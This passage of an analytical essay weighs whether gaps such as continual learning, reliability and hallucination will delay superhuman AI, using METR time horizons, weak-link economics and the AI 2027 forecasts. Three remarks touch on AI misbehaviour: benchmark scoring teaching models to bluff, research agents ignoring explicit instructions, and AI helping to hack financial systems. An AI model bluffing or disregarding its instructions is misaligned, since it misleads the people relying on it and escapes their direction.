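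Greenblatt responds that models don't need to learn as efficiently as humans. Developers can train a model once on far more experience than any person has, then run as many copies as they like. Models can also use more computing power on each piece of feedback. He expects methods like these to fully automate AI research before any model matches the best people at learning from few examples.

He also roughly estimates what would happen if a model did match them. A human brain may perform about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and AI companies would soon use 10²⁷ in a training run, equivalent to more than 3,000 lifetimes. A model that learned as efficiently as a person, with the same computing power for each experience, would quickly become vastly superhuman. So this gap may not close until shortly before the question of superhuman AI is settled.

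Whether inefficient learning is a hard roadblock depends on the task. Where practice is easy to repeat, it only makes training more expensive. It may be a real obstacle in work where each case is new and examples are few, such as founding a company in a new industry. There are hardly any measurements of progress on that kind of work.

### Reliability

Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that if language models turned out to be economically disappointing, the reason would be reliability, because people would have to double-check everything. He didn't expect this to happen. The worry rests on a simple calculation. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 100 steps right is

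0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To complete such a task 99% of the time, it would have to get 99.99% of the steps right.

LeCun has used the same formula against language models in general. If each token has a probability e of making the answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. Reasoning models have weakened this argument. Under the formula, a model that solves 90% of the problems on which it writes 10,000 tokens can make a fatal error only about once in 95,000 tokens. More likely, models make many mistakes and recover from most of them.

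The formula assumes that nobody corrects errors. If the model in the example notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps remain wrong, and it completes 90% of the 100-step tasks. People also rely on correction, as when an accountant who doesn't add perfectly checks that the totals agree.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a model misunderstands one task in a hundred, gets every step of it wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of the tasks instead of 37%.

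METR's time horizons show that real errors are far from independent. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time each task takes a person. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, since 0.5^0.32 is 0.8. METR's estimates for two models from November 2025 don't fit that ratio.

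| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 52 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |

Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead on the first measure and behind on the second. It could do some tasks that take people many hours but failed at some that take them less than half an hour. Its ability was jagged even within a single field, so a customer can't assume that a model that succeeds at a long task will also succeed at a short one.

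METR has since revised its tests and estimates, and warned in May 2026 that the tests cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months rather than staying flat. However, many employers need much more than 80% reliability, and telling 99% from 99.9% would take hundreds of long tasks.

Research on agents' reliability is less encouraging. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured, among other things, whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task and whether it can predict its own failures. Across 14 models, it found that reliability improved only slightly despite large gains in ability. Similarly, on the long computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, the best model at launch earned more than half of the partial credit but fully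 completed only a fifth of the tasks.

Stating falsehoods is a separate reliability problem, because the error often looks exactly like a correct answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors to two causes, the first of which is pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns in its training text, but no pattern lets it work out a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to give false answers for at least about 20% of birthdays.

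The second cause is the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns, so training for such scores teaches models to bluff. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

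On this account, false statements are not a hard roadblock, and the proof by Xu and colleagues doesn't show that they are. A system could avoid them entirely by answering from a fixed list of facts and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The difficulty is making a model that is also useful. Claude's lower rate of false answers on SimpleQA suggests that developers can already reduce false statements by having models answer fewer questions, though this requires the model to estimate when it is likely to be wrong.

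Bar-Hillel called it the "80% fallacy" to think that the last 20% of a job takes a quarter of the effort that went into the first 80%. He expected it to take many times that effort, and a few percent to remain out of reach however much effort was made. Driverless cars fit the first part of this prediction. In 2007 several cars finished a race through mock city streets organised by DARPA, the American military research agency. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public only in 2020, in part of Phoenix. The reliability gap was slow to close, and thirteen years is long compared with AI forecasts, which often run to 2030.

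### Whether the room for roadblocks is shrinking

The Hacker News commenter thought there were fewer areas every day where a hard roadblock might remain. Past failed predictions seem to confirm this. Ambiguous words in translation, Winograd schemas and ARC puzzles all looked like barriers, and models got past each of them.

That record would be one-sided in any field, because a prediction that something will never happen can be refuted but never confirmed. The list of refuted predictions about language models would grow even if several hard roadblocks lay ahead.

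A fairer test is to check an old list of limitations against current models. Models have made large gains on three of the five limitations Aschenbrenner listed in June 2024, but not on memory or familiarity with the user or company. By that count, the number of gaps that may be hard roadblocks has fallen by about half in two years.

The commenter is probably right that there are fewer subjects where a roadblock could exist. But the range of possible roadblocks has shrunk less when measured by the amount of work affected. The remaining candidates concern how a system learns and how far someone can trust it, which matter in nearly every job. Gaps in tasks that are hard to verify also tend to go uncounted, because researchers mostly build benchmarks for things they can score.

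### How long a new method would take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that even if one of these gaps is a hard roadblock, it doesn't follow that superhuman AI is far away, as many people conclude. Superhuman AI will probably still use neural networks, since the brain is one, and even LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning, though not language models. So the missing invention might be about as big an advance as the Transformer of 2017 or modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

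To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which says that something that has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

T / (T + t).

If T is the nine years since the Transformer, the chance of a comparable invention is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. The table adds the other half of the forecast and a third starting point that Alexander doesn't use, the 1989 description of catastrophic forgetting.

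| Clock starts with | Years by 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 37 | 12 years | 37 years | 111 years |

The first two rows support Alexander's claim that nobody can rule out a short wait, but they also give a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 and 48 years, respectively. The third row shows how much the estimate depends on the starting date. Alexander counts from the last big invention, but an invention as big as the Transformer might not solve the problem. Researchers knew about catastrophic forgetting before deep learning and the Transformer arrived, and neither solved it. But few people worked on it for most of those 37 years, and it became commercially urgent only recently. Alexander notes that the number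 of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, which should shorten the wait whichever starting date is used.

He also expects a new method to spread quickly once it exists. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. Patel is less sure that having the computing power removes the delay. It took about a year and a half to get from the release of GPT-4 to o1, even with plenty of money available and though training a model to solve maths and coding problems with checkable answers sounds simple.

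Alexander also argues that AI companies have little reason to bet on anything else while larger models keep getting better. If progress stalled, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, and one of them would work. Machine translation offers some support. Weaver already had the idea of using the surrounding words in 1949, but it needed computers and collections of text that did not exist yet. Modern companies have both. But Alexander's argument assumes that one of the existing proposals is right, and in 1962 Bar-Hillel and his colleagues could not have told which of their own proposals would work.

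If a new method arrived within three years, the iteration argument as stated would have failed, but its forecast would hardly change. The two sides of the dispute over continual learning have closer forecasts than their arguments suggest. Patel, who sees no obvious way to fit continual learning into present models, gave even odds in 2025 that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by 2032. The *AI 2027* co-author, who expects clumsy fine-tuning to develop into continual learning, gave even odds for the end of 2028.

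## What one open gap does to the whole

Suppose continual learning stays unsolved for another ten years while every other ability keeps improving. The result might be a superhuman system with a poor memory, or a system that can't fully replace anyone. Which description is more accurate depends on how abilities combine, which premise 5 doesn't address. The premise is almost true by definition once every gap has closed, but people disagree about how much a system can do while a few gaps remain.

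### Two ways to average ten scores

An exam total lets strengths offset weaknesses, so a brilliant mathematician can pass despite poor French, but a chain can hold only as much as its weakest link. These two rules give very different results for GPT-5 on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues. Rescaled so that full marks in each domain are 100, its scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0 (for long-term memory storage), 40, 40, 60 and 30. The arithmetic mean is 57. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product, is 0 because one score is zero.

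Here is what happens if memory storage improves and nothing else does.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0 |
| 1 | 57 | 39 |
| 10 | 58 | 49 |
| 100 | 67 | 61 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean overstates progress because general intelligence requires competence in every domain. His alternative uses a family of averages,

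M_p = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p),

where the s are the ten scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati takes the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Combined |
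|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

He starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, not 57. His geometric mean is 16 rather than 0 because he replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. The result depends largely on that choice, and would have been about 39 if he had used 1% of full marks instead.

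The combined score can also rank systems oddly. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage would get about 38, slightly less than one that scored 40 in everything. Fourati points out that GPT-5's combined score of 24 is closer than 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions. The two measures no longer match, because models whose weights stay fixed after training now score 95% on ARC-AGI-2, while a zero for memory would still keep them below 40 on his measure.

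The geometric mean also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. Treating memory storage and retrieval as one ability with a score of 20, counted twice to keep its weight, would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 49 and leave the arithmetic mean at 57.

Neither average is right for every job, because different jobs need different abilities. Translating a letter requires no memory of last week, so GPT-5's zero for memory makes no difference. A personal assistant needs that memory every day, and being perfect at calculus doesn't make up for lacking it. Fourati says no single number can capture general intelligence, and recommends reporting several.

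These averages also come from separate tests, so they can't show whether a system can use its abilities together. Long tasks, such as those in OSWorld 2.0, are a better test of that. Even the best models left most of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks unfinished.

### Reverse salients

Ethan Mollick suspects that a weakness such as memory may last while an AI's other skills become superhuman, and that even a small weakness can prevent full automation. In *The Shape of AI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing from when GPT-5.2 was new, he doubts that progress will be as smooth as optimists suggest. Their argument, which he attributes to a drawing by Tomas Pueyo, is that human ability is mostly fixed and AI ability is growing, so even an AI's worst skills may eventually be better than ours.

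He borrows a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, who studied how electrical systems developed. Hughes noticed that progress often stalled on one technical or social problem, which he called a reverse salient. Fixing that problem let the whole system move forward.

Mollick's example from AI is making slides. Models could already read a book and pick out its main points, which is the intellectually demanding part of the task. But they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Image generators were too poor to help until Google released Nano Banana Pro, which could draw legible text and detailed scenes. Google's NotebookLM then began producing each slide as a single picture, in almost any style. Users still couldn't edit the pictures, so some of the gap remained.

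His other example is Cochrane reviews, which combine the available studies on a medical question. According to Mollick, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 reviews in two days, a job that would have taken people about 12 work-years. The AI screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. Mollick says these limits accounted for less than 1% of the errors, yet he concludes that an expert must still handle such cases.

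One could question that conclusion, since the human reviewers made more mistakes overall, and agents can now send emails if they are given access. Still, the example shows why a small amount of remaining human work matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the expert's part took 2% of the original labour, or about three months. The AI would have cut the work by 98%, and the expert would now account for nearly all the time. If the AI learned to do the expert's part too, the job would shrink from three months to two days.

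Both sides can use this. A sceptic can say that the expert is still employed, and would be right until the last gap closed. Closing it would then bring a sudden gain, an optimist can reply, that earlier progress on whole jobs wouldn't have predicted. Mollick adds that AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, as they did with maths, though he thinks each such advance has so far exposed more work that needs people.

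Some bottlenecks come from outside the model. A model may find ten times as many promising drugs, but trials still need patients to take each drug for months, and American regulators still require people to review the applications. Even if Premise 5 is true, new medicines would still arrive slowly.

### The weak-link model

Economists use the same family of averages to describe production. In a weak-link model, output depends on many tasks, and doing more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Take a job with two equally important tasks, and let a and b be the amounts done. If output is their harmonic mean,

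Y = 2 / (1/a + 1/b),

then a = b = 1 gives an output of 1. If AI can do the first task in unlimited quantity, 1/a falls to zero and output rises to 2. However much better the AI then gets at that task, output stays at 2.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, derives a general version of this limit. Fully automating tasks that account for a share s of spending multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − s). Automating 2% of spending therefore raises output by at most about 2%, automating 50% at most doubles it, and automating 90% multiplies it by at most 10. Going from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 10 to 100, so most of the possible gain comes from automating the last 10%.

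This limit assumes that people keep doing the same tasks. If the person who used to do the first task moves to the second, b rises to 2 and output to 4. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues similarly that a one-time gain could be very large even if 10% of tasks could not be automated. If everyone moved to that 10%, they could do ten times as much of it, and output would rise at least tenfold.

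Economists' forecasts tend to be much lower. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links. Its main example is a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), from which it cites a projection that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. But in that paper's fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13% by then, according to the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner. A weak-link model can therefore produce very different forecasts, depending on how quickly the remaining tasks are automated.

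### From code to released software

Software is a good place to test the model because developers leave a record of each stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using their public activity and Microsoft's data on which AI tools they used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. They compared how the two developers' output changed from its average in the 11 weeks before adoption.

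The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request asks other developers to review changes and merge them into the project. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while an interactive agent writes and edits it under supervision.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
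| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Autonomous agents, which work without supervision, added about another 34% to commits. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood's September 2026 summary from MIT Sloan, gives the combined effects as up to 180% for coding activity and 30% for releases. That comparison is a little unfair because autonomous agents can't publish releases, so they add nothing to the 30%. Without them, the figures are about 140% and 30%, still a large difference.

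Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They fitted a weak-link formula to the autocomplete results, and the best fit corresponds to p = −3, which is stricter than any average Fourati used. On those estimates, even unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9%, roughly what autocomplete already achieved. They call the model highly stylised. Interactive agents did better than it predicted, probably because the agents also help with later stages.

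Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate the early figures. Demirer and colleagues tested this on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%, far less than the agents did. AI also writes wordier code, which would inflate the number of lines but not releases.

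The release figures also come from a smaller group than the commit figures. The calculation needs a starting level, so it leaves out anyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adoption, and only 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code users in the commit analysis remained. If they were unusually active developers, we would expect smaller gains, since interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active. But Demirer and colleagues found the same decline from code to releases at different levels of prior activity, so the difference between the groups can't explain all of the decline.

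Releases may also take longer. Their number was rising gradually over the 30 weeks, and a team may put more features into each release instead of publishing more often. The study measured little of the software that companies write for internal use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one company for 28 months, by the end of which AI tools wrote most of their code. It also points to review as a bottleneck.

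More software has reached the public, but people don't seem to use more of it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Total ratings for each month's new apps stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people have only so much attention to give them. If attention is the limit, better AI programmers wouldn't help much.

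### Working around an open gap

A system with open gaps can still matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra's Erdős proofs required no memory of earlier projects, and an AI can out-argue a champion debater in one conversation even if it remembers nothing afterward. When a gap does limit the system, a person or other software can fill it. The expert does this for the medical reviews, and OpenAI's context features did it in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

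The effect of a gap depends partly on where it falls. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the gains from automation depend on the order of tasks as well as how many of them AI can do, because each hand-off between AI and a person has a cost. Suppose AI can do eight steps of a ten-step job. If people do the last two, there is one hand-off. If they do the third and the seventh, there are four, and at each one someone has to work out what has been done so far.

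Causing harm may take fewer abilities than doing useful work. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because damaging a single link can disrupt a whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if it couldn't run a company for a year.

Workarounds are least effective for the gaps that look most like hard roadblocks. Emailing a researcher is a separate step, so an expert can do it and give the model the data. Remembering what a client has wanted over the past six months is part of nearly every step, so a person who supplies that memory has to follow the whole job. Poor reliability also requires a person throughout, because someone has to check every line if nobody knows which ones are wrong.

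## Turning a list of gaps into a date

If one open gap can hold back a whole job, the date of superhuman AI depends mostly on the gaps that close last. The most detailed attempt to calculate such a date is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. It lists seven gaps between a system that does very well on one benchmark and a superhuman coder, estimates how many months each would take to close, and adds the months up. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates with the same method.

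The target is a superhuman coder, so it covers only one profession. At that point, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these coders as it has research engineers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. People could still decide which experiments to run.

### Seven gaps and their estimates

The calculation starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster on a chip. People scored a median of 0.66 after eight hours, and the best model in early 2025 scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic set the target at 1.5, which they thought the best person could average. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026, though Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

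RE-Bench tasks are scored automatically and require little knowledge of existing code, unlike most of an engineer's work. The seven gaps are meant to cover the difference. Each milestone includes the ones before it, so an AI has to pass them in order. The table gives the median estimates in months, with 80% intervals in brackets, assuming that AI keeps improving at its 2024 pace.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
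|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | The same with over 500,000 lines of code | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | The same without tests, from a vague description | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that affect each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
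| Specialisation | The actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | All of this at the required speed and number of copies | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Unknown gaps | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The first row comes from METR's time horizons. In Lifland's middle estimates, the 80% horizon rises from about 2.7 hours, when RE-Bench is saturated, to about 90 hours. That is five doublings, which take 15 months at three months each. The simulation also lets the pace of doubling change, and its median is 18 months.

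The other rows had much less data. For feedback loops, Lifland guessed ranges for how far models fall back when they can't pick the best of several scored attempts, how small a part of the problem that is, and how much of the problem the earlier milestones would already have solved. OpenAI's o3-mini combined these ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, which he kept because it seemed roughly right. Jurkovic calculated about 6 to 12 months but settled on a median of 3, partly because practice on easily checked tasks might transfer to tasks that are harder to check.

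FutureSearch was more pessimistic about this row than about any other. Schwarz, who explained the company's estimates, argued that if a task takes a person six months, people may need about that long to produce training examples for it or check the results. He also doubted that changing 20,000 lines in a huge code base is just a longer version of a small change.

The last step converts months at the 2024 pace into calendar time. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, with the speedup building gradually on the way there. In the model, about half of AI progress comes from algorithms and the other half from computing power, which AI does not speed up. The model also halves the growth of computing power from 2029, and subtracts a few months because companies have better AI systems internally than they have released.

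In the model, Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. After considering factors outside the model, such as geopolitics, Lifland moved to 2030, Jurkovic to 2028 and FutureSearch to 2033.

### Why the medians don't simply add

The totals in the table are useful for comparing the forecasters, but 42.5 months is not Lifland's median for closing all seven gaps. Suppose there are two gaps, and each takes 1, 3 or 30 months with equal probability. Each has a median of 3 months, so the medians add up to 6. If the gaps are independent, there are nine equally likely totals:

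2, 4, 4, 6, 31, 31, 33, 33, 60.

The median total is 31 months. Either gap alone is unlikely to take 30 months, but there is a 5 in 9 chance that at least one will.

If both gaps always took their short, middle or long times together, the totals would be 2, 6 and 60, and the median would be 6. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7, between that case and full independence, because whatever makes one gap hard to close probably makes others hard too. Most of their estimates follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of large values. Treating all seven of Lifland's estimates as lognormal gives a median total of roughly 50 months.

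### The allowance for unknown gaps

Lifland allowed 5.5 months for difficulties missing from the list, which is 13% of his total. FutureSearch allowed 14.7 months, or 20%. Data about the known gaps can't determine the right allowance, because it depends on how far a forecaster trusts the list to be complete.

Schwarz's leading candidate for an unforeseen difficulty is communication between agents. Even on a well-defined project, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, who does what, and how to combine the results. But someone has already thought of this difficulty, so it could have had its own row. FutureSearch also published identical reasons for the unknown gaps and for feedback loops, so it may have counted some problems twice.

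There are still good reasons to prefer the larger allowance. The list has no row for continual learning, although FutureSearch mentions that agents will need memory to keep track of what different people in a company want. It also has no row for ignoring explicit instructions, which was one of the ways Kirgis and colleagues' research agents failed in 2026. Critics pointed out that the list also leaves out coming up with new ideas. Lifland replied that a superhuman coder doesn't need much of that ability. That is fair given the definition, but a system that is superhuman at everything would need it.

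Lifland himself seems to have thought 5.5 months was too little. His overall forecast was 2030, more than a year later than his model's, partly to allow for mistakes and unknowns. By the end of 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

### Objections and a coding error

A critic who went through the code in 2025 found that the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores did not feed into the simulation. The simulation instead used each forecaster's own date for reaching a score of 1.5, and those dates differed considerably from the curve's. Lifland defended adjusting the data by judgement, but agreed that the model might not need RE-Bench. The RE-Bench step was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizons.

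The critic also objected to how the model treated time horizons. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. With the doubling time of 4.5 months that they estimated for March 2025, an endless series of doublings would take only

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon would then become infinite in less than four years, even if it started at a billionth of a second. This affects the seven-gap model less than the simpler model Lifland and Jurkovic published with it, because the seven-gap model follows the curve only as far as month-long projects. Lifland defended the curve by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the curve has to shoot up at some point. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, he said he chose the 10% because it seemed roughly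 reasonable.

The other rows are even harder to check because they describe the progress of systems that don't exist yet. Lifland agreed that many of the estimates had little empirical support, but he thought the model was the least bad one available and challenged others to do better. Its estimates may still be inaccurate, but the method is useful because it shows where forecasters disagree. FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, and almost all of the difference comes from engineering complexity, feedback loops, cost and unknown gaps.

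Another critic thought spending on AI couldn't keep growing at its current rate past about 2028. If building a superhuman coder took slightly more progress than the spending up to then could buy, it might arrive many years late. Lifland expected a more gradual slowdown.

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a mistake in their code, in the part that calculates how much AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives. If the speedup starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, they had intended the halfway value to be

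1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) ≈ 1.87,

but the code calculated

1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) ≈ 3.06.

The model therefore included much more help from AI than they intended, and the error made its median about nine months too early. Lifland also found a mistake in his reasoning about cost and speed. Correcting it would have raised his estimate for that row from 6.9 months to about 9 to 22, depending on the data.

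### Replacing the list with a trend

By then Lifland had revised the model once. In May 2025 his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030, mainly because the new version better accounted for diminishing returns, where improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

In December 2025, the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project published the *AI Futures Model*, which dropped the list of gaps. It extrapolates METR's time horizons to the point where an AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, then estimates how quickly AI would take over the rest of AI research. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031. In the team's own comparison, its simpler April model, which also relied on time horizons, gave January 2027 with the closest matching settings.

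About two years of the five-year difference came from expecting AI to help less before it can do all the coding. New settings, slower growth in chips and staff, and the need for chips to run experiments each added about a year. The team said improving the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. A forecast that can move this far for such reasons should have a wide range. Lifland gave an 80% chance that full automation of coding would arrive between mid-2027 and 2085.

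Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had expected faster progress than the new model predicted. He was unimpressed by talk of limitations, because AI had overcome one after another for ten years. The Hacker News commenter made much the same argument. But Kokotajlo found it plausible that continual learning and learning from little data were real limitations. He wasn't sure AI needed to overcome either before it could greatly speed up its own development.

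In mid-2026 the team added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, expected uplift minus one to double every five months, and guessed that coding would be fully automated at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts full automation in the first half of 2028.

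This result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at about 4 in a survey that April, and starting from 4 cuts the wait to 13 months. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low, and starting from 1.04 makes the wait 44 months. Still, the team's record so far is better than this uncertainty might suggest. By its own assessment, AI has progressed at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

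With the new methods, forecasters don't have to name every gap, but they do have to choose a threshold. Lifland told AXRP that people disagree widely about how long a time horizon amounts to full automation, and about how the trend will change before reaching that length. He thinks forecasts will depend on people's intuitions until more of them agree on a trend.

### The chance that every gap closes

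Adam Khoja's forecast in Khoja and Hiscott covers many more abilities but requires only the level of a well-educated adult. In October 2025 he gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 on the ten-ability definition of AGI by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said newer models had made him more confident.

A model could score 95 with some small gaps, but not without any memory storage, which is worth ten points. So Khoja must think there is at least a 50% chance that models will earn about half of those points by the end of 2028. Yet he and Hiscott call memory storage the most uncertain of the gaps and the only one that needs a breakthrough.

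Khoja doesn't calculate his forecast from separate estimates for each gap. Anyone who tried would have to decide how strongly the gaps are linked. Suppose there are ten, each with a 90% chance of closing by a certain date. If they are independent, the chance that all ten close is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If the gaps are perfectly correlated, so that either all close or none do, the chance that all of them close is 90%. Someone can be confident that each gap will close on time and still have good reason to doubt that all of them will.

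The gaps are linked to some extent, because they depend on the same chips, researchers and investors. Suppose there is an 8% chance that funding collapses and no gap closes. Otherwise, each gap has an independent 97.8% chance of closing, so the overall chance for any one gap is still 90%. The chance that all ten close is then 74%. A small risk that affects every gap therefore makes a large difference if it accounts for most of the doubt about each one. For memory storage, much of the doubt is about whether anyone will find the right method, which has little to do with progress on hearing or vision.

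### The gaps that are left

The simplest way to predict how fast the remaining gaps will close is to look at how fast the earlier ones closed. This works if the gaps are about equally hard, as Laplace's rule assumed. If they aren't, the easy ones close first and the ones left are harder.

Suppose there are 20 gaps. Sixteen are easy, each with a 50% chance of closing in a given year, and four are hard, each with a 2% chance. The table shows the average outcome.

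| Years passed | Gaps still open | Share of them that are hard | Share expected to close in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 11.9 | 33% | 34% |
| 2 | 7.8 | 49% | 26% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 65% | 19% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 79% | 12% |

After four years, about 77% of the gaps have closed, an average of 30% a year. If a forecaster expected that rate to continue, they would predict 0.8 open gaps after another five years. The expected number is actually 3.4, nearly all of them hard. The prediction is too low because the forecaster judged the hard gaps by the record of the easy ones, not because any gap has become harder or anyone is working less.

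One could test whether real gaps differ in difficulty by taking an old list of weaknesses and recording when each was resolved. If all gaps were equally hard, one open for eight years would be as likely to close next year as one found last month. If they differ, the old ones should close less often. The test has to compare gaps within the same year, because growing budgets speed up work on all of them. It should also account for how hard people have tried, since some old gaps may be open only because nobody cared about them.

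One year in which no gap closes would not settle the question. The chance that none of five open gaps closes in a year is 17% if each has a 30% chance of closing that year, and 53% if each has a 12% chance. Two such years in a row would be better evidence, because the chances of that are 3% and 28% respectively.

The evidence so far suggests that gaps close at different speeds. Models went from failing ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, to nearly solving it in 16 months, while catastrophic forgetting has been an open problem since 1989. A forecast based on progress with the puzzles would probably be too optimistic about when forgetting will be solved.

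### Whether AI can speed up the rest

The main reply is that researchers will have more help from AI with the later gaps than they had with the earlier ones. Suppose this help doubles the chance of closing each hard gap every year, from 2% in the first year to 4% in the second, 8% in the third and so on. After six years, an average of 0.7 of the four hard gaps would still be open, compared with 3.5 if the chance had stayed at 2%. Kokotajlo expects something like this. Even if continual learning needs a new approach, he thinks one will come soon after AI has greatly accelerated research.

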